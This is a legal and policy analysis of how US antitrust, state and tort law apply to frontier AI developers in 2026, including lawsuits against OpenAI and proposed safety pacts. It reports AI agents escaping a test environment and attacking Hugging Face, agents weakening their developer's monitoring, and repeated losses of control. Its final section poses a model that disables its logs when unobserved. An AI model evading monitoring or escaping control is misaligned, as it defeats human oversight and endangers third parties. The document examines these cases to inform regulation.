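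The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that relying on industry regulators could work reasonably well for familiar uses of AI, but objects that nobody would oversee the development of frontier models. Autonomous hacking, uncontrollable behaviour and help with biological weapons do not belong to any one industry, so no industry regulator would set binding rules on them. The framework also asks Congress to stop states from regulating frontier development, which would leave developers with voluntary standards they could abandon. The center does not insist on a new agency, and would consider giving the job to an existing one or to a coordinating body.

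Events since March have strengthened that objection. The center described the risks as "still hypothetical", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months later. The administration has taken some steps on frontier models. In the framework, it asked Congress to help national security agencies understand them, according to Urwin, and the government has since reviewed models for hacking ability, used export controls and opened the FTC investigation. None of these steps requires developers to follow safety rules while training a model.

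Ferguson has defended the administration's preference for existing law, saying in September that Congress should consider new powers only if consumer protection and product liability law prove inadequate. He added that Congress should not listen only to the leading companies about how to regulate them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that ten days earlier he had questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions. His suspicion is reasonable, since large developers could shape a new agency's rules to burden smaller rivals. But the same companies would have even more influence over the industry-led standards that the White House prefers.

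## Does antitrust law let AI companies agree to slow down?

Federal antitrust law probably forbids the leading AI companies to agree among themselves to pause training, even if safety is their only reason. They have much more freedom to share research on dangers or adopt a common test. Amodei's September proposal relied partly on companies coordinating their pace, so antitrust law, one of the government's strongest powers over the industry, could block a precaution that the industry's leaders say they want.

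### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so in 1911 the Supreme Court read the Act to cover only unreasonable restraints. A court can fine a company up to $100 million, and it can fine an individual up to $1 million and imprison them for up to 10 years. The Justice Department can also sue in civil court to stop an agreement, and the FTC can challenge it under its own statute. Customers who prove that an agreement cost them money can recover three times the amount.

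Intent would be much easier to prove here than in a case against a developer for an intrusion by its agents, where it is the main obstacle to prosecution. The Supreme Court required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), but executives who sign a pact with a rival do so deliberately. In practice, the Justice Department reserves criminal charges for plain cartels, in which competitors fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, usually in secret. A safety pact that the companies announced would more likely lead to a civil suit.

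### Pausing training

Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means they are unlawful whatever reasons the companies give. Price-fixing is the standard example. Agreements to limit output often get the same treatment, because scarcity raises prices. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep it off the market, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions.

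A joint pause in training looks somewhat similar, since the companies would hold back better products that competition would otherwise push them to sell. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports an exemption, and accepts that even a joint decision to give new models only to trusted partners at first could be a *per se* violation. But the Supreme Court has told judges to reserve the *per se* rule for familiar kinds of agreement, and a pause in AI training is new. Companies that paused could also keep selling their existing models without limit.

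The closest precedent is a 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal. AI companies would be delaying a possible hazard rather than a safety improvement, but like the carmakers' alleged agreement, theirs would be an agreement between rivals on how fast a technology should advance.

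If a court did not apply the *per se* rule, it would use the "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A benefit to public safety might not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, holding that Congress had chosen competition and that competitors could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

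That is very close to the argument for a pause. Lawyers for the AI companies might argue that customers want safety and that a pause would give developers time to build it. A judge would then ask why customers would not reward a company that took the time on its own. The reason is that most victims of an uncontrolled model would not be its customers, but antitrust law tends to leave out the benefit of protecting people who aren't customers.

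### Sharing findings and setting standards

An agreement to share safety findings is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down. If OpenAI told Google how its agents had escaped from a test environment, both companies could fix the weakness and customers would lose nothing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning applies to AI safety findings. The antitrust risk grows if the companies also exchange prices, launch dates or plans for unreleased models, because each could then work out how long it can delay a release without falling behind the other.

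A formal research venture can also register under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Registration limits what successful plaintiffs can recover to their actual losses, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Just Security argues that safety research moves too fast and too informally for the Act to help much.

A common testing standard carries more antitrust risk than shared findings, because companies can write a standard that shuts out their rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit could face antitrust liability for packing a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. AI companies would face less risk if an independent body wrote the test, smaller developers had a say, and each company decided for itself how to respond to a bad result.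 If they all promised to stop training whenever a model failed, the standard would amount to an agreement to pause.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September, before there was any formal pact, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a slower pace would make their subscriptions worth less.

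The case looks weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and public support for a proposal with unsettled details may not be enough. The companies also kept releasing models, so subscribers would struggle to show that they had lost anything. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption, which the Supreme Court has protected from antitrust claims since 1961.

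But even a weak case can be expensive to defend, and a company's lawyers must consider the chance of paying triple damages to millions of subscribers. The suit also shows that companies can't rely on the Justice Department's leniency alone, because customers can sue over an agreement even if the government doesn't.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei's essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building defences against competitors.

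The Justice Department and the FTC could not have granted all of this, because they can promise not to sue but cannot override an act of Congress.

The reply was consistent with what officials had said before. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another. A pact to slow down would reduce that rivalry. But the administration has not rejected every form of cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. European competition law would also complicate a pact, since an American exemption would not bind the authorities there.

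The companies' case starts from a collective-action problem. Each developer might prefer to spend longer testing a model but fears losing customers to rivals that do not. If all of them waited, none would fall behind. Just Security gives the example of several companies that want to give the government more than 30 days to examine their models before release, but only if their competitors do the same.

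Uncertainty may also discourage cooperation that is probably legal. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety work. The best evidence of the problem is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation by rivals, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

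This testimony shows that company lawyers are cautious, but not that the law forbids the conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to start giving the public confidence in its safety work. Just Security's essay is not neutral, because its writers developed an earlier version of the exemption now before Congress. It does concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies from cooperating.

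Opponents think an exemption would protect a cartel. Law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. She fears that if they were allowed to collude, the threat of lawsuits would no longer push them to build safer products, and they would build up political power together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

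The cartel argument is hard to dismiss because the leading companies could profit from a pause. They would save enormous sums on computing while still charging for existing models. They could also set the terms in their own favor, for example by ending the pause once the slowest of them had caught up. A company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still profit from the agreement, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether fear or profit had shaped it.

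Most antitrust experts asked about this for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred that the government regulate frontier models in advance. Regulation would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that separately obey a federal rule are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to join a pact.

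Teachout seems right that most exchanges of safety information need no exemption, though clear guidance would help. Guidance would not be enough for a joint pause, because it cannot make an illegal agreement legal. Congress would have to change the law to let companies arrange a pause privately, and that change would permit the kind of agreement that a cartel could most easily exploit.

### A bill that would allow joint delays

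Congress already had a proposal before the September debate. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a matching bill in the House. Senators also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

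The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) stresses the danger of Chinese companies distilling American models, but the bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, AI that improves itself dangerously, and a serious loss of people's ability to monitor or shut down a system. It would let companies share information about these risks, or agree to delay training or releasing models to reduce them.

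Before a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, naming the risk and the limits they planned. They would not need approval, but the department could ask a court to stop them if their plan seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall. The public would not see the notice.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another aim. This requirement is the bill's main protection against cartels, but it could also deter an honest pause, because every participant benefits when its rivals slow down. A company might not learn until trial whether a judge considered that benefit insubstantial.

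The bill states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but oddly does not repeat this for joint delays. Under the exclusive-purpose test, a court would probably still refuse to exempt such conduct, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

### Routes under existing law

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But informal White House approval does not shield companies from antitrust law. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* said that federal officials had known about their scheme, and the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. Trump's signature on the September accord would not protect its signatories if they later agreed to slow down.

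**A business review letter** is the simplest official route. Companies describe a plan to the Antitrust Division, which can reply that it does not intend to sue. The division can change its mind, but says it has never prosecuted a company that fully disclosed its plan and received such a letter. Reviews often take months, although in 2020 the division promised answers within a week for COVID-19 projects. The letter does not stop customers or states from suing. It would suit a shared testing programme, but would give companies little protection if they agreed to pause training.

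Officials could also favour companies they like. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Justice Department's antitrust division this summer without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate.

**Section 708 of the Defense Production Act** gives much stronger protection. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement under it have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 is permanent.

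Under section 708, the government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Officials then work out the agreement with the companies and supervise the meetings. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate their response to the pandemic.

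An agreement to hold back models that could attack power grids might qualify, since the Act covers critical infrastructure. But the pandemic agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, and an opponent would ask whether section 708 also covers an agreement to produce less. The bigger obstacle is political, because Trump's administration would have to find a threat serious enough to justify the agreement after Trump had called the worst danger a hoax.

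### Slowing down alone

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can stop training on its own whenever it likes. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

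The delay needed no waiver, but its effect may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals do not have to wait. The usual objection to acting alone, given in Fudan University's summary of one proposal for an international pause, is that a laboratory that stops while others advance falls behind without achieving its safety goals. That objection is less persuasive for a short delay, which can still give one company time to fix its own weaknesses.

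Anthropic can also announce its delay publicly, but it should be careful about inviting others to join. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valissis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told analysts on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not agreed to anything. If Amodei offered to extend Anthropic's delay on condition that OpenAI and Google matched it, he would risk a similar FTC action.

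## What can states and injured people do?

States have brought more cases against AI companies than the federal government has. At least ten sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, under their own consumer protection laws and the judge-made law of negligence and nuisance. When Trump wrote in September that "we" already have tremendous power over AI companies, he probably meant the federal government, and the president cannot order a state attorney general to start or drop such a case. People injured by an AI company can also sue, and they too rely mostly on state law.

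### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It blames the chatbot for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and addicting children, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a state counterpart of the FTC Act. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida also brought negligence and product liability claims, and sought civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13. The complaint expressly excludes federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

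In late September Florida went much further and asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models, according to a Reuters report that Zweifel-Keegan cites in *A view from DC*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). But each state filed in its own courts, which Zweifel-Keegan attributes to wanting local juries to hear the cases.

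Arizona's claims are typical of those made by states that rely only on consumer protection law. Arizona says that OpenAI lied about ChatGPT's safety, hid design features that make users dependent on it, released it without adequate testing, and let it give unlicensed medical and legal advice. It also says OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and concealing the hacking that followed. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and a claim under a children's privacy law.

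The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No federal agency appears to have asked a court for similar limits. A state judge would probably hesitate to halt research in California over what a company told consumers in Iowa. A deception case would lead much more naturally to an order to stop making false claims about testing.

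OpenAI replied that it had built safeguards for teenagers into ChatGPT and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It also claimed that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states' allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI launched a version for teenagers (Associated Press, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). That would help OpenAI resist an order to change the product, but it would not excuse earlier violations.

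California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about loss of control. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

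The suit relies on two broad laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a judge to end a condition that endangers or obstructs the community, such as a polluting factory. Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, so California avoids the main obstacle to a federal hacking prosecution. Boone reports that the state wants OpenAI to add new safeguards and give up any profits from the challenged practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

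Nuisance is the more ambitious claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. But Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI's tests resemble a polluting factory more than opioid sales do, because its agents interfered with strangers' property. The state will still have to persuade a judge that the danger continues after OpenAI's repairs.

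All ten cases are at an early stage, and no court has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The states have reason to hope for a settlement, because in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end claims by nearly every state. But most of those states had sued in 2023, about three years earlier, and frontier developers now release new models within weeks of one another.

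### Subpoenas and a criminal investigation

State attorneys general can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). In August, a group of 15 states led by Iowa began a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

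At least one state has opened a criminal investigation of an AI company. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that prosecutors were investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors had reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and Uthmeier said that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. OpenAI denied that its chatbot was responsible. No charges against the company have become public.

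Florida's prosecutors would face much the same difficulty as federal ones, because a chatbot's answers do not prove that any employee intended the crime. Florida's investigation still matters to a company's executives, because the president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones.

### What California and New York require of developers

In September 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

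| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same thresholds |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
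| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer's plan must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees who disclose serious dangers.

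SB 53 also covers models before release. It requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. Federal export controls and the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 mostly don't cover internal use.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the July attack hurt no one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The two cases OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its monitoring, are closer to this second category than the July attack is.

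Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators to help enforce the state's new laws. But the cover page of his November complaint cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 mainly provides for fines, and a $1 million fine would have little effect on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

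Neither law lets an official stop a release or a training run. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. Both laws now mainly require developers to write down their precautions and follow them. This gives outsiders something to check, but each company still chooses how careful to be.

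### The campaign against state AI laws

Trump wants to remove laws like these. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI instead of 50 state ones. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list.

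The attorney general set up the task force in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*), but this did not suspend any state law. For that to happen, Commerce must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must block the law, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

The department's best-known challenge is to Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to stop the law, and later that month the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer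 thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. It is unclear whether the task force was behind the move, because the department did not answer when Axios asked (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not concern race or sex. Federal lawyers could argue instead that these laws burden commerce between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to a California law that effectively set standards for pig farms across the country. The companies might have a better case that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, and an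 executive order is neither. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

Congress could change that, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House renewed the request in a different form in its March 2026 framework.

Trump calls existing law sufficient while trying to remove the part of it made by states. He can defend this as consistent by saying that federal law is enough and that state laws only add cost and confusion. Developers would face real expense if 50 states defined a safety incident differently, and a model trained in California affects people everywhere, so there is a reasonable argument for a national rule.

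But the administration also relies on state law. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, cites product liability, which is almost entirely state law, as one reason new federal powers can wait. The March framework, however, asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, which could weaken Florida's claims about mass shooters. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to take the opposite position, saying there would be "no liability shield" for AI safety risks (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026).

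The December order also told officials not to propose displacing state laws on child safety. The administration would therefore keep the laws that protect teenagers from chatbots but remove other state laws that have no federal equivalent, including the only ones that require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes. That is hard to defend by arguing that existing law is already strong.

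### What an injured person must prove

Someone who sues a developer for **negligence** must show that, more likely than not, the company failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the injury. The company must also have owed that person a duty of care, and the harm must be of a kind that courts compensate. Negligence does not require intent, so Hugging Face could sue even if OpenAI meant no harm. Its lawyers would start with the fact that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert.

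OpenAI's point that every laboratory has the same problem would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Causation is hard to prove when a person acts on a chatbot's advice, because the company will argue that the user's own decision caused the harm. In a large cyberattack, a bigger obstacle could be that courts usually do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued over lost trade, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover those losses. Similarly, if a swarm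 of AI agents shut down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops could lose sales and receive no compensation.

**Product liability** can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company took reasonable care. The injured person generally has to prove that the product departed from its intended design, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. For unsafe designs, many states require evidence that a safer design was feasible. A lawyer suing an AI company can point to missing features, such as an age check or a rule that ends a conversation about suicide, even though nobody can identify a faulty part in a model with billions of weights.

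Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the maker of the chatbot he used. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims over the app's design go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. Product liability would be little help to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold or released the system it was testing.

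Damages can make companies more careful about harm of this size. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls. It may have planned them already, but the suit gave it a strong reason to hurry. OpenAI now faces about 80 injury and state lawsuits in the United States, by an unofficial count on the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World. According to the site, one or two big defeats could bankrupt the company.

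### Harm larger than the company

Bankruptcy limits how much the threat of liability can deter a company, even though the prospect of it frightens executives. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to run a test with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can pay at most the $1 trillion it has, and its shareholders normally do not have to cover the rest, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. If a precaution costs $20 billion and removes the risk, it is worth taking for society, but a company that considers only its own money will not take it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

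Insurance can help with smaller risks, since an insurer that expects to pay will inspect the company and charge it more if it is reckless. But insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic's share filing warned, and in the worst case no one would survive to bring a lawsuit.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the disaster. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. The July attack is the kind of near miss he has in mind. But the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face's clean-up had cost $5 million,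 a punitive award within that range would be less than $50 million.

### Teachout's argument

Zephyr Teachout, who opposes letting AI companies coordinate a slowdown, argues in The Capitol Forum that people who ask for a wholly new legal system wrongly assume the existing one can't prevent catastrophe. In her view, investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, so dangerous ones never get built. The SEC can stop a share offering that conceals a serious risk, and she writes that investors will stay away once the risk is public. She wants Congress and the states to strengthen these laws by giving private people wider rights to sue and whistleblowers better protection, and to add new safety laws.

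Teachout's best evidence comes from cars and medicines. Injury lawsuits made cars safer, exposed drug risks that regulators had missed, and produced information that led to new safety rules. But those industries survived and learned from many separate injuries. With a frontier model, it might be too late to learn after a first catastrophe.

She made her claim about investors on 26 September, and events since then have gone against it. A month later Anthropic published its share filing, with its warnings of catastrophe, and on 10 November it amended the filing again, still preparing to sell shares. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic above, since investors share in all of the profits but can lose no more than their stake.

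Teachout is more convincing on decentralised enforcement. She fears that AI companies could win over a single federal regulator, and since June the president has been able to fire FTC commissioners who defy him. A company would find it much harder to win over 50 state attorneys general, who answer to their own voters. State attorneys general sued OpenAI while the FTC was still gathering documents, and a state investigation brought out California's figure of 80 losses of control. But state enforcement has its own political biases, and a small state may lack the experts to assess a frontier model.

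A recent private lawsuit will test how much citizens can do without a regulator. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also lists recent incidents, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

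The groups are not asking for damages, so they avoid the problem of a harm too large to pay for. But California lets private plaintiffs use this law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, so these groups may qualify. They would then have to explain what a judge should order. They say in their complaint that "Defendants must be stopped", but a court would need to know which training runs to stop and what would make them safe enough to resume.

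## Can existing law stop a dangerous model before it does harm?

Federal officials have very little power over a frontier model while its developer is training it. They gain some when the developer offers it to the public, but most of their powers become useful only after the model has hurt someone. The timing of each power matters as well as its strength, because a model can do harm before customers get it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

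### From training to harm

| Stage | What federal officials would know | Who could order a halt | How fast | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly what the developer chooses to tell them | Nobody with clear authority | Hours, but a judge could suspend the order within days | Ordinary review, which the government would probably lose |
| Use inside the company | The same, plus answers to any agency's demand for documents | Commerce, for foreign staff only | Hours | Very limited |
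| Release | Test results, if the developer joins the voluntary review | Commerce, for foreign users, which may force a full shutdown | Hours | Very limited |
| After harm | What victims, journalists and the developer report | A judge, if the FTC or a state asks; Commerce, as at release | Days to years | Full for a judge's order, very limited for Commerce's |

A developer does not have to tell any federal agency when it starts a large training run, how much computing power it is using or what the model can already do. Biden ordered developers to report much of this, but Trump revoked the order. Officials might guess from chip sales or electricity use that a run is under way, but not what the model has learned. The president could order the company to stop, but no statute clearly supports such an order. The company would ask a federal judge to suspend it, and judges can rule on emergency requests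 within a day or two.

Before releasing a new model to customers, developers often use it internally to write code and run experiments. At this stage, export law could stop foreign employees from accessing the model, but not American ones.

The government has acted fastest around a model's release. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. Both companies had many foreign customers and good reasons to stay on good terms with officials.

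More officials can act once a model has done harm, but they may learn of the harm late, as Australia's government did after the Medicare breach. The FTC or a state attorney general can ask a judge for an emergency order against the developer. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, but an indictment does not itself shut the model down.

### A model that hides from its monitors

Suppose that engineers at a San Francisco company discover that a model they are still training turns off its activity logs when it detects no sign that anyone is checking. Their tests also suggest that it could break into the networks of many hospitals, banks and power companies. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and it has not attacked anyone.

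No general federal law requires the company to tell anyone. Nobody has committed a crime, so the company is not concealing a felony. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers attacks on a company, not attacks its software might carry out. If the company is about to sell shares, it may have to correct its prospectus, but it owes that duty to investors and could meet it by postponing the sale. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

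A developer might have promised more. When Commerce lifted the June export controls, for example, Anthropic agreed to report security risks. An FTC demand for documents might cover the engineers' notes, but companies usually have weeks to answer. California's SB 53 might require a report to the state if the model hid from its monitors outside a test designed to make it do so. That law also protects whistleblowers, so an engineer could call federal officials even if the company did not.

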